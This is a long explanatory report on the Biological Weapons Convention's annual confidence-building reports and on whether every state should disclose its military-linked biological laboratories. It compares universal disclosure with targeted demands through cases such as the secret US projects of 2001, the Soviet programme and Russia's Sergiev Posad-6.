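# Should every state have to account publicly for its military-linked biological laboratories?

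## What the biological weapons treaty asks states to disclose about military-linked laboratories

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has 189 member states, but it does not provide for inspections. Many members have laboratories where soldiers or defence-funded civilians study dangerous pathogens, usually for biodefence, which is research to protect people, animals or crops from biological weapons. A laboratory preparing a weapon would need many of the same specialists, sealed rooms and organisms, so an outsider who sees only the building cannot tell whether its work is defensive or offensive. Governments have disagreed for decades over how much each of them should disclose about these laboratories and whether the same requirements should apply to all.

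The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes a handbook for officials who prepare the treaty's annual reports. The *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) lists studies of how pathogens cause disease, of toxins and of airborne particles as both offensive and defensive activities. It lists test and evaluation as an offensive activity, but this is also a standard budget line for defensive facilities. The handbook distinguishes offensive from defensive programmes by the aim of the state funding the work.

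Article I of the treaty commits members never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that protective or other peaceful purposes cannot justify. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. No pathogen is illegal in itself. Whether a state may hold one depends on what it intends and how much it keeps, so it may hold a pathogen for vaccine research but not for an arsenal.

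Three other articles bear on disclosure. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper from the treaty's secretariat, Article V commits members to consult one another about problems with the treaty. Under Article VI, a member can ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach. Members must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens, but each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Article X gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and requires them to apply the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

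### Which laboratories are military-linked

In this report, a military-linked laboratory is a biological laboratory that armed forces or a defence ministry run, fund or staff. The term includes civilian laboratories that work under a defence contract.

An army institute is easy to classify as military-linked. The Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich had 65 staff, 41 of them military, and the German defence ministry funded its work, according to its entry for 2011, which UNODA reproduces as a model. A university department with a defence grant is harder to classify. It counts as military-linked for the work that the grant supports, even if all its staff are civilians and most of its research is unrelated to defence. Such arrangements are common. The German defence ministry spent about 13 per cent of its €9.13 million biodefence programme in 2011 on contractors and other outside facilities.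 A laboratory in one country that another country's defence ministry funds is the hardest to classify. Its funding makes it military-linked, whoever owns the building, but the host may regard it as a public health laboratory and the funder may regard it as the host's.

Neither high containment nor biodefence is a reliable sign of a military link. Australia has reported several civilian laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, that take no money from its defence department. The Munich institute had a military link but no level 4 rooms. Germany also ran a biodefence programme of about €5.9 million under its health ministry, in a civilian institute for disease control. A military hospital laboratory that only diagnoses sick soldiers would have a military link but do no biodefence work.

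Diplomats have had trouble with this boundary too. In the late 1990s the BWC Ad Hoc Group, whose negotiations on a protocol to the treaty later failed, drafted an article on the facilities that each state would declare every year. The draft had square brackets, which marked wording that delegations had not agreed on, around "military", "biological defence", "all" and the phrase that would have covered facilities regardless of who owned or controlled them.

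### The annual reports

Without inspectors, the treaty's members depend largely on what they tell one another. In 1986 the Second Review Conference agreed on yearly exchanges of information, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the first version covered high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research and contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 member states met in the spring of 1987 to settle the forms, and the first reports were due that October.

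That version had no section on biodefence programmes. The Third Review Conference added one in 1991, along with forms on legislation, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine plants. This was the largest change to the system so far. Members made smaller changes in 2011, when they dropped the form on scientific contacts, cut parts of the one on outbreaks, and amended the entries on laboratories and legislation. The forms have not changed since, so the questions about military work are substantially the same as in 1991.

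The treaty text does not mention the reports, but UNODA tells officials that every member is required to take part, because the 1986 conference decided by consensus that states "are to implement" the measures. Later conferences have used weaker language, urging or calling upon members to report, and a state that does not report faces no penalty.

Six forms remain, lettered A, B, C, E, F and G, with a cover sheet on which a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. Form B is for outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern, and members consider those near a declared laboratory especially important. The United Kingdom used it to report the escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a laboratory in Surrey in 2007. Form C covers a state's policy on publishing research, Form E its laws and regulations, and Form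 G its vaccine plants. Forms A and F provide most of the information about military-linked laboratories.

Form A has two parts. In part 1, a state lists every facility with maximum containment laboratories on its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. For each one, it gives the name, responsible organisation, address, number and size of containment units, general scope of the work and sources of funding, and must indicate whether the defence ministry provides any of the money. A state with no such facility need only tick a box for the highest biosafety level it does have, and does not have to name any laboratories.

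Part 2 concerns biodefence and is much more detailed. The state first declares whether it has a national programme. If it does, it describes the programme's objectives, total funding and structure, the share of the funding that goes to contractors, and what they do with it. It then completes a separate sheet for each facility, public or private, that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the programme. The German sheet for Munich, for example, gives the laboratory floor area as 1,325 square metres, of which 67 were at biosafety level 3, and the staff as 21 scientists, 38 technicians and 6 administrators. It also breaks down a budget of about €5 million, describes the research in four short items, lists the year's publications and states that the institute carried out no outdoor studies of biological aerosols. Germany filed five such sheets, four for defence ministry facilities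 and one for the civilian institute.

On Form F, a state reports whether it has had any offensive or defensive programme since 1 January 1946 and, if so, when it ran and what kinds of activity it involved. The state must summarise offensive and defensive programmes separately, but it decides how much detail to give. The British entries show that a report can be incomplete without any evident intent to mislead. In 1992 the United Kingdom described an offensive programme that ran from 1940 to the late 1950s. Twenty years later it added wartime experiments on attacking livestock, which officials had found while reviewing old files. No earlier report had acknowledged these experiments, and no other government had been in a position to point out the omission.

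### What the forms leave out

Some of the gaps result from reporting thresholds. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, where much military work takes place (as at the Munich institute), are named only if they belong to the biodefence programme and account for a large enough share of it. A university group with one defence grant among many will usually be counted only in the total for contractors. States have also interpreted "programme" differently, and one proposal made between 2018 and 2020 sought to clarify that Form A covers civilian as well as military biodefence. Other proposals would have extended Form G to animal vaccines and to factories that make human vaccines under a foreign licence.

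The disclosures can also miss laboratories abroad. A state reports on what is under its "jurisdiction or control anywhere", which would include an overseas base but would not clearly include a laboratory that the state funds and a foreign government owns and runs. The host would have to name that laboratory only if it had maximum containment or a substantial role in the host's own biodefence programme. Both governments can therefore answer every question correctly and leave the laboratory out. Russia has proposed an additional form to cover military medical work in other countries.

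A more basic limit concerns Article I, whose test depends on purpose, type and quantity. On Form A, states name the types of organism they study but do not have to report the amounts they hold. Purpose is covered only by the state's own description of its objectives. The publication list includes only publicly available papers, so a reader cannot tell how much of a laboratory's output is secret. A complete and truthful Form A would give another government a good idea of where to look and whom to ask, but little basis for concluding that the work was defensive.

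Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's support unit, told a working group of members in August 2025 that confidence-building measures (CBMs) are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed to assess compliance, according to the United Nations (2025) transcript. Forms E, F and G all have the word "declaration" in their titles, but in arms control a declaration normally means a statement that a treaty obliges a state to make and that inspectors can then check. Members of the chemical weapons treaty make such declarations. No inspector checks a CBM report, and the support unit has no mandate even to analyse its contents.

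Russia, Iran, Switzerland and Panama all told the session that confidence-building measures (CBMs) cannot replace verification, meaning agreed procedures for checking whether a state keeps its obligations. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), part of a series of meeting reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes broad agreement that CBM reports lack the detail needed to judge compliance. Delegations differ over what to do about this. Switzerland and Panama thought that some of the forms could one day serve as declarations in a verification system. But CBW Events notes that if the forms required more detail, states that already struggle with the present ones might stop reporting.

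### Who reports, and who can read the reports

Participation was poor for most of the system's history but has improved quickly. Half the members took part for the first time in 2021, when 92 submitted reports. There were 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about 60 per cent of members. By 12 September 2025 the BWC Implementation Support Unit had received 108 for that year and expected a new record. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Feakes credited training and outreach for much of the rise, and warned that the gains could reverse if the voluntary contributions that fund most of this work stopped.

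The annual totals don't show how irregularly many states report. Only 63 members reported every year from 2020 to 2025, and 67 met the April deadline in 2025. A state's filing record is also a poor guide to whether it is trusted. Between 2017 and 2021, Russia, China, India, France and Germany reported every year, Iran reported once and North Korea never did. Iran has since begun reporting regularly.

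A state's report to other governments is a public account only if anyone can read it, and the state chooses whether to allow that. Reports are restricted by default, and UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* explains that the public can open one only if the state has consented. Only member governments can open restricted reports, using a password, and a 2006 rule forbids passing the information on without the state's express permission. In August 2025, about 65 per cent of that year's reports were restricted. The public ones came from roughly 36 states, fewer than one member in five. Participation has grown, but the public share has hardly changed from the 35 to 40 per cent recorded between 2017 and 2021.

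Scientists, journalists and legislators have no access to most of the system. Member governments can see everything that other members file, but few of the officials responsible for confidence-building measures regularly read other countries' reports. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list restricted access, low participation, doubts about completeness and a shortage of analysis among the system's main weaknesses.

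What states are asked to disclose may slowly change. In August 2026 the working group provisionally agreed the CBM section of its draft report, with wording meant to balance proposals for new or altered forms against voluntary measures. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), no state has to stand by any section unless the whole report is agreed. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its recommendations would then go to the review conference due in 2027.

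### Three meanings of an equal rule

At the same August session, India proposed that any verification arrangement apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". For disclosure, this could mean that states have the same written duty, bear the same practical burden, or face the same scrutiny and consequences afterwards. A rule that is equal in one of these respects can be very unequal in another.

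Under the same written duty, every state has to answer the same questions by the same date. The treaty's confidence-building measures (CBMs) already come close to this. All members have the same six forms, the same deadline and the same choice between public and restricted filing, whatever their record or alliances. However, the CBMs cover only treaty members. Israel has neither signed nor ratified the treaty, Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and none of the three takes part in the exchange.

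Every state gets the same questions, but some need much more work to answer them. New Zealand, with no maximum containment laboratory and no biodefence programme, could complete part 1 of Form A in a few lines, while Germany needed five facility sheets and figures from three ministries. A state with a large programme also risks more by answering honestly, since what it describes may include real defensive secrets. Yet the states with the most to report are often the best equipped to report it. When the support unit polled national contact points at a workshop in 2024, a third of those who answered spent more than two weeks on the report, and almost half needed guidance or substantial help. Some countries told the unit that their contact points have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries or from laboratories, which makes it hard for them to find out what there is to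 declare.

Under the current system, states have little assurance of equal scrutiny and consequences once they submit a report or fail to submit one. Any member may raise a doubt under Article V, but it can question a rival and leave an ally alone, so two states could file matching answers and only one of them face questions. Members also lack a working annual forum in which to treat such cases evenly. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on rules of procedure and that a meeting planned for three days ended on the first. Since 2022, members have not properly discussed the support unit's annual report, which includes the figures on CBM participation, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025), which traces the blockage to Russian objections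 over the role of observers.

The consequences for states are even more uneven. Kiribati, which joined the treaty in 2025, has the same forms to complete by 15 April as the United States, Russia and China. It presumably has much less to report, and unlike them, it has no veto if another member takes a complaint to the Security Council.

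## The case for one disclosure rule for every state

A universal rule would give every state the same duty to account for its military-linked laboratories, whatever its record or alliances. The alternative is a targeted demand, in which governments ask a named state for information or access they do not ask of others. The arguments for a universal rule concern consistency, the security dilemma, legitimacy and coverage, and none depends on the others.

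Governments that favour equal rules tend to want them binding and verified as well. India's August 2026 proposal for "equal and non-discriminatory" verification covers how officials implement a duty as well as how it is worded. A system that required the same form from every state but sent inspectors only to unpopular governments would presumably not meet India's standard. CBW Events reports that, in the same discussion, the United States queried the phrase "legally-binding".

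Algeria had taken a similar position a year earlier. According to the United Nations' transcript, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), its delegate called for a binding instrument with "robust, universally applicable verification provisions" as the only credible basis for lasting trust. South Africa, speaking for the African Group, said the annual reports could not replace such an instrument. Neither statement singled out military laboratories, and a new instrument would bind only the states that joined it.

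The idea of requiring disclosure predates the treaty. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, cites a British working paper from the negotiations of the late 1960s that proposed giving civil health authorities access to any research that might prompt allegations. The paper also proposed opening such research to international investigation and, as far as national security allowed, to the public. The American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text left out the word "research", and the treaty does not require such openness.

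### The secret American projects revealed in 2001

The arguments from consistency and from the security dilemma both draw heavily on one New York Times report, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) reported on 4 September 2001 that secret biological research had begun under President Clinton and that the Bush administration meant to expand it.

In Clear Vision, begun in 1997, the CIA built and tested a model of a small Soviet-designed germ bomb. The agency feared the weapon was on sale abroad and had failed to obtain one. In Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, assembled a small production plant in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. Officials said the model bomb had no fuse and both projects used only harmless substitutes for germs. Under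 Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, and to test the American military vaccine against it. The agency had not made the strain when the story appeared.

In 2004, the arms control scholar Tucker pointed out in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the United States had left these projects out of its annual CBM reports. Clear Vision and Bacchus were the clearer omissions, since the anthrax strain was still only a plan. To Tucker, the Bush administration's defense of the omissions seemed to imply that the reports covered only Defense Department work. That would exempt Clear Vision, a CIA project, but not Bacchus, a Defense Department one. The omissions were awkward for the United States, which had long presented its reports as a standard for others and still offers to help other governments prepare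 theirs.

Some of the secrecy was within the government. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the Nevada plant to the White House, and that nobody had briefed Clinton on the programmes. A CIA spokesman said the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and congressional committees on its own work. Officials compiling a national report are unlikely to be able to include a plant that the White House does not know about.

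The White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive, RFE/RL (2001) reported. In the US government's record of the briefing (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001), Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that the treaty allowed states to hold small quantities of an agent to study how to protect against it, and that legal reviews so far had found the anthrax plan compliant. Asked why the work had been secret, she said that some countries were trying to do very bad things and that the less they knew, the better.

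Critics focused on the model bomb. Some lawyers read Article I's ban on weapons and delivery equipment as unconditional, unlike its rule on germs, which depends on purpose. A State Department official had argued inside the government that the ban covered even a partial model. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the administration's reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal".

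The most useful evidence for a universal rule came from officials who worried about how the projects would look. They said if a country that Washington distrusted pursued a model bomb, a germ factory and a more potent anthrax at the same time, the work "would draw vociferous protests". Each project had its own explanation, but together they copied the main steps towards an arsenal, and a foreign intelligence service would have seen those steps without the explanations. A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object to such work elsewhere. Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the treaty if Iran had secretly done the same.

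### A reason that applies in both directions

Governments that demand an account of a military-linked laboratory usually say that outsiders cannot tell a defensive laboratory from an offensive one. According to the consistency argument, if this justifies questioning a Chinese institute, China can use the same reason to question an American one. The United States must then either answer China's questions or find a different reason for its own demand.

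Clarke's briefing contains a small example of the difficulty. She had just said that recreating the Russian strain would comply with the treaty when a reporter asked whether Russia had complied in making it. Instead of saying yes, she replied that the United States was concerned about the spread of such technology, whatever the source.

Leitenberg asks at what point the United States decides that another country's programme is offensive. It cannot be at the research stage, because American policy since 1969 has allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs where defence requires it. The United States had also treated its own building of a single munition, some testing and the production of small quantities as defensive. He wrote that nobody had ever said where defensive work became offensive. In 2002, American officials accused Cuba of a limited offensive effort, and the press reported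 that Cuba was experimenting with anthrax. Leitenberg noted that the United States, Britain and Israel had all been experimenting with anthrax for decades.

*Research Not to be Hidden*, by Harris, a former White House official responsible for nonproliferation, offers a fairer approach. She considered the Russian laboratory that had made the modified anthrax, the Ohio laboratory that was waiting to copy it, and an Australian university laboratory whose work on mice had unexpectedly pointed to a possible weapon. She judged that none of them had broken the treaty but that all of them raised legitimate concerns.

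The same reasoning suggests how to answer more recent demands. In an October 2021 joint statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China and Russia urged the United States and its allies to disclose their military biological work at home and abroad. Governments that doubt the motives behind this demand could still welcome it and ask China and Russia to meet it too. If all three countries agreed, outsiders would learn more than they would from an American answer alone. A refusal by China or Russia would also be informative.

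A government can consistently question one state and not others if that state once lied about a weapons programme or if there is evidence against it. The argument only excludes treating ordinary secrecy or high containment as suspicious just because it is in another country. In August 2025, for instance, Belarus said it needed to be sure that dual-use work would be impossible at a new Lithuanian biotechnology park with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above. Hardly any laboratory of that kind, in Belarus or elsewhere, could give that assurance.

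### How defence can look like preparation for attack

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Tucker argues that biodefence is especially prone to this. Governments cannot see one another's intentions, so they react to capabilities, and one state's secret defensive research gives its rivals reason to start or expand their own. Programmes that begin as defence may later become offensive. Steinbruner, in *The Protective Oversight of Highly Consequential Biological Research*, similarly warns that secrecy breeds "reverberating suspicion", in which competing programmes could create the threats they were meant to counter. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, concludes that American research of this kind makes attacks more likely by weakening the international norm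 against deliberately causing disease.

The 2001 revelations support part of this account. In two of the three projects, the United States was reacting to what it thought others might have. The CIA copied a Soviet bomb because it feared that other countries were buying such bombs, and the Pentagon planned to copy a Russian strain whose makers described their work as peaceful research. There is much less evidence for the next step, in which a rival responds to the American work. Tucker says only that rivals may do so. Biodefence grew in several countries in the following years, but fear of terrorism gave governments a separate reason to spend more.

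The Russian strain also complicates the case for openness. Its makers had described it at a conference in Britain in 1995 and in a scientific journal in 1997. The journal article alarmed the Pentagon, and the United States asked for a sample. Russia had still not supplied one by September 2001, although the institute had applied for an export licence the month before. The suspicion began with a disclosure and persisted because Russia did not follow it up. A universal rule that only required states to disclose what work existed might therefore cause more alarms of this kind, unless it also gave other states a way to get their questions answered.

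American officials objected instead that declaring biodefence sites and opening them to inspectors would reveal the country's weaknesses to adversaries. Tucker proposed a compromise in which the United States would list all its biodefence projects, including classified ones, in its annual report, but omit technical details that could help an attacker and explain the omissions. This would remove much of the risk, though even a project's title can reveal what its sponsors are worried about.

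The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Reducing Biological Risks to Security* (2008) applied the same thinking to several countries. Its advice to the incoming Obama administration treated closed Russian laboratories, China's opacity and the growth of American biodefence as parts of one problem, and recommended stronger reports for "mutual reassurance". Harris and Tucker were among the dozen specialists who took part. Much of the scholarly case thus comes from a small circle of Americans who inferred, from little direct evidence, how foreign governments saw American laboratories.

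### Why states resist being singled out

The legitimacy argument is that states are more willing to accept a rule, and to keep obeying it, if their accusers are bound by it too. The BWC working group also decides by consensus, so a rule that named particular states would need those states to agree to it. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions, and both would probably be on any list drawn up in Washington.

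Something similar happened in public health when Indonesia declined to share H5N1 influenza samples with the World Health Organization. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took the dispute as a sign that developing countries were losing patience with disease surveillance that mainly benefited richer ones. Flu samples are not military secrets, but the lesson probably still applies that governments may stop supplying information if they see the rule requiring it as one-sided.

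Many governments with little to disclose may accept a rule that applies equally to every state, but the state with the most to disclose may still reject it. The draft protocol of 2001 would have required all its members to disclose certain biodefence sites, and the United States rejected it. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep some biodefence projects secret was a significant reason. Clarke denied that the projects had influenced the decision, although she also complained that the protocol would reveal information about American biodefence.

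### What a list of suspects would miss

A targeted demand covers only the states that somebody already suspects. No list drawn up by Washington would have included the plant in Nevada. A list based on current suspicions would also do little to correct older accounts. Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, examined why South Africa had still not revised its declaration of its apartheid-era biological weapons programme two decades after apartheid ended. Paxton and Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, write that it has been "exceedingly difficult" to identify which countries have developed such weapons.

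Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, gave another reason for covering every state. He told members of Congress that the best place to hide an illegal programme was inside a legal one (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). If states had to declare all their legal programmes and open them to visits, a state that wanted to cheat would have to choose between using a site that inspectors might enter and building a separate secret operation. MacEachin wanted to force illegal work out of legal laboratories, where it was easiest to hide, though he did not expect inspectors to catch anyone in the act. His argument depends on the visits, because a state that only has to fill in a form can describe the hidden work as biodefence.

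Suspicion has been a better guide than the coverage argument implies. American intelligence officials suspected both the Soviet Union and Iraq of making biological weapons before defectors revealed the full extent of the programmes in the 1990s, so both countries could have faced targeted demands. But the officials were far from certain. MacEachin recalled that American analysts were still arguing over whether the Soviet programme existed when a whistle-blower came forward.

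Wider coverage also helps only if someone reads the reports. In the support unit's 2024 poll, only 7 per cent of national contact points said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, so evidence of an unsuspected programme could be published and still go unnoticed.

### The same five questions for four laboratories

Suppose four military-linked laboratories had to answer the same five questions: who runs and pays for the laboratory, what its work is for, what the public can read about it, whether the state acknowledges any secret projects there, and which outsiders may enter. The American laboratory is Battelle's at West Jefferson, Ohio, which was to make the modified anthrax. The Russian one is the State Research Center for Applied Microbiology at Obolensk, near Moscow, which made the original. The others are a Chinese military institute of microbiology and epidemiology and the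 British defence laboratory at Porton Down. Most of the evidence on the American, Russian and Chinese laboratories dates from 2001 to 2008.

Ownership is fairly easy to establish. Battelle is a contractor that worked for the CIA and the Pentagon. The Chinese institute belongs to the defence ministry's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, according to NTI's *China Biological Overview*. Porton Down belongs to Dstl, the British defence ministry's science agency. Obolensk was a Russian state centre that had been part of the Soviet weapons programme. By 2001 it was also receiving Pentagon money for a joint project on anthrax monitoring, so a disclosure rule based on funding would have required both the United States and Russia to report it.

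Asking about purpose would reveal almost nothing, since all four governments would say that the work was for protection or medicine. What they have made public varies more. The Russian scientists published their disputed experiment, while Americans learned from a newspaper of the plan to copy it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) states that China has reported every year since 1989 and lists the subjects covered, including biodefence, but names no military laboratory. Dstl's *The truth about Porton Down* gives some figures on animal experiments and on the more than 20,000 volunteers who have taken part in studies there since 1916.

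The American answer about secret projects in 2001 was plainly inadequate. Nobody outside the other three governments can say whether their answers would have been better, because Form A does not show how much of a laboratory's work is classified.

Access is uneven too. Home Office inspectors visit Porton Down several times a year, sometimes unannounced, but they are British officials checking on animal research. Obolensk had American research partners, while Tucker wrote in 2004 that the Russian defence ministry's own biodefence laboratories were closed to Western scientists. West Jefferson would probably have been open to international inspectors under the protocol that the United States rejected. Specialists convened by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation saw tentative moves towards openness in China but still found its activities opaque.

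The United States did badly on secret projects, and Russia and China on access. A demand aimed at only one of them would have missed the failings of the other two, which supports a universal rule. But the American failings are well documented largely because officials talked to reporters and a spokeswoman had to answer questions about them. If exposure were the main penalty for an incomplete account, the rule would penalize open societies more often than closed ones.

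### Equal duties and unequal records

Opponents object that a universal rule treats states that keep the treaty the same as states that break it. The US government has formally accused several members of violations, and its officials see little sense in asking Britain the same questions as a state with a hidden weapons programme. They may also fear that completing the form would make a state with such a programme look respectable.

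Supporters reply that states can be required to disclose without being accused of anything. Public companies have to publish accounts whether or not anyone suspects them of fraud, and investors still trust some companies more than others. Governments could likewise ask every state the same questions and judge the answers in light of each state's record. A universal duty might even make suspected states easier to question, since the request would no longer imply guilt and they would find it harder to justify refusing by saying they had been insulted.

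This is a good answer on guilt, but a weaker one on the burden of disclosure. An honest state gives away real information, while a violator can file a false report. The Soviet Union and Iraq both insisted that their weapons programmes were defensive. Without some means of checking, an equal duty could harm the honest state more than the dishonest one, which is one reason to want verification as well as better forms.

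A false statement can still be useful to people who can test it. Iraq formally told United Nations inspectors that it had no biological weapons programme. Leonard told the 2001 congressional briefing that the inspectors did not believe this, kept visiting laboratories for years, noticed things nobody could explain, and eventually uncovered the programme. They had that access because the Security Council had imposed inspections on Iraq, and on no other state, after the 1991 Gulf War.

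## The case for demanding more from states under suspicion

The Security Council singled out Iraq because of what Iraq had done, and supporters of targeted demands would treat military-linked laboratories the same way. In their view, states differ too much for one rule to suit them all. Some have run illegal weapons programmes and lied about them. Some let journalists and legislators look into defence research, while others prosecute people who talk about it. A government that asks Russia and New Zealand the same questions and gives their answers equal weight ignores most of what it knows about the two countries.

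Scrutiny is also limited because the BWC has no inspectors and few officials read other countries' annual reports. Agencies that do have inspectors cannot count on their budgets. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes American limits on funding for two international agencies, although the State Department credits both with advancing American security. If only a few analysts are available, supporters of targeting would rather have them study Russia's laboratories than Kiribati's.

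Equal treatment may also protect violators. A state with a hidden programme can complete the same forms as its neighbours, count towards the same participation figures, and cite both when another government raises doubts. The U.S. State Department (2025) complains that Russia does roughly this, consistently reporting "nothing new to declare" about biodefence while its defence ministry rebuilds Soviet-era laboratories.

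Advocates make a similar case about China. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Secretive Work in Biotechnology* argues that, whatever the origins of COVID-19, the United States has good reason to worry about Chinese research that could be used against it and its allies in a conflict.

A full demand on a single suspected state might resemble the one Stricker (2026) makes in a brief on Russia's chemical weapons. She wants inspectors to visit suspect Russian facilities and, if Russia refuses, the other members of the chemical weapons treaty to suspend its voting rights and jointly penalise it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, however, have no inspectorate to send, and Russia could veto a complaint to the Security Council.

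### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union is the strongest precedent for treating states differently. It joined the BWC in 1975 but kept its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people after an accident at a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The US government addressed Soviet violations in a report to Congress in January 1984. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia confirmed the programme's existence only in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

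A government had thus joined the treaty and broken it for years, and the annual reports expected from every member had not exposed it. Its programme stayed officially secret for five years after those reports began. But the early forms did not ask about biodefence or past weapons programmes, so they were a weak test of what the same rule for every state could achieve.

American suspicion was correct, but eight years passed between the report to Congress and Yeltsin's statement, which came from a new government with its own reasons to break with the old one. An outbreak in 1979 also cannot prove what Russian laboratories do now. The State Department connects the two by asserting that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. It also says Russia has acknowledged the old programme only in part and has made it a crime to disclose information about it. A state with nothing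 left to hide would have less need of such a law, although governments also guard old secrets out of habit or embarrassment.

### The American findings on four states

The State Department sets out its accusations in an annual report on compliance with arms control treaties. The April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, makes separate findings on four BWC members. Some concern Article II of the treaty, which requires members to destroy any biological weapons they have or convert them to peaceful use.

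| State | Finding | Annual CBM reports, according to the State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefence; never revealed any defence ministry site |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | One empty report, in 1990 |
| Iran | Raises concerns under Article I; has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes | Two since 2011, both incomplete |
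| China | Past activities raise concerns under Article I; too little information to say whether it eliminated an earlier programme | Every year since 1989, with no mention of the earlier programme |

The department accuses only Russia and North Korea of breaking the treaty. With Iran, it struggles to tell some permitted research from work that would be illegal, and it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open. That may be why it does not allege that Iran has a programme, which it defines as an effort that the leadership has approved.

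The U.S. State Department softened its finding on China in 2025. Its previous report (U.S. State Department, 2024) said that China "continued to engage" in activities with potential weapons uses, while the new edition says that China "previously engaged" in them. But the analysis under the new finding still describes toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions in 2024, and the department gives no reason for the change.

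Newspapers sometimes overstate the findings. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military was using artificial intelligence in its biological and toxin research. The department had written only that China was probably capable of using public AI tools to advance weapons-related work.

The public text gives far too little evidence to support its conclusions. On North Korea, it lists abilities that many countries with a biotechnology industry share, such as producing bacteria and editing genes, and separately asserts that a weapons programme exists. It is more specific about China's past, stating that an offensive programme ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao. China says that it has never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. A reader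 without a security clearance cannot settle the matter.

### China's missed meetings

American officials have also complained that China will not discuss these concerns. The two governments had planned a video conference in 2020, but China did not appear, citing unspecified technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) described this as the first such refusal in four years. In 2021 the United States tried to reschedule the meeting for early 2022, but China cancelled again, according to the U.S. State Department (2023).

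Some contact continued. American and Chinese officials spoke on the margins of the BWC review conference in late 2022, though mainly about American proposals to strengthen the treaty. In November 2023 they met in Washington for arms control talks that included questions of compliance. The two missed meetings and partial resumption suggest that China would rather avoid the subject. A state with a hidden programme would want to avoid it, but so might a state that saw no benefit in answering a rival's accusations.

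The United States held no discussions with Iran about its compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, 2023 or 2024. It held none with Russia in 2023 or 2024, even though its accusation against Russia is one of the most serious it can make against another member. The State Department does not say who was responsible for the lack of talks.

### New buildings at Sergiev Posad-6

The best public evidence about a current Russian site comes from commercial satellites. Sergiev Posad-6 is a restricted military site north-east of Moscow, where the Soviet armed forces tried to make weapons from the smallpox and Ebola viruses. It belongs to the defence ministry's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute. In October 2024, the Washington Post published satellite images of a major expansion there, according to Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons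 lab in Russia*.

The Lowy Institute reports ten new buildings totalling more than 250,000 square feet, or about 23,000 square metres. Several look like laboratories for very dangerous pathogens. Asia Business Daily's *Russia Greatly Expands Secret Military Facility for Biological Weapon Research* mentions dozens of air-handling units on four of the new roofs. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence company, also reports underground construction and a possible power plant.

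The images make it likely that Russia is building high-containment laboratories on a large scale. They cannot show what the laboratories are for, because a defensive laboratory needs the same ventilation as an offensive one. Russian officials say the site will be used to study deadly diseases to protect the country against bioterrorism and pandemics. The site's scientists helped develop Sputnik V, the Russian COVID-19 vaccine, according to Grey Dynamics.

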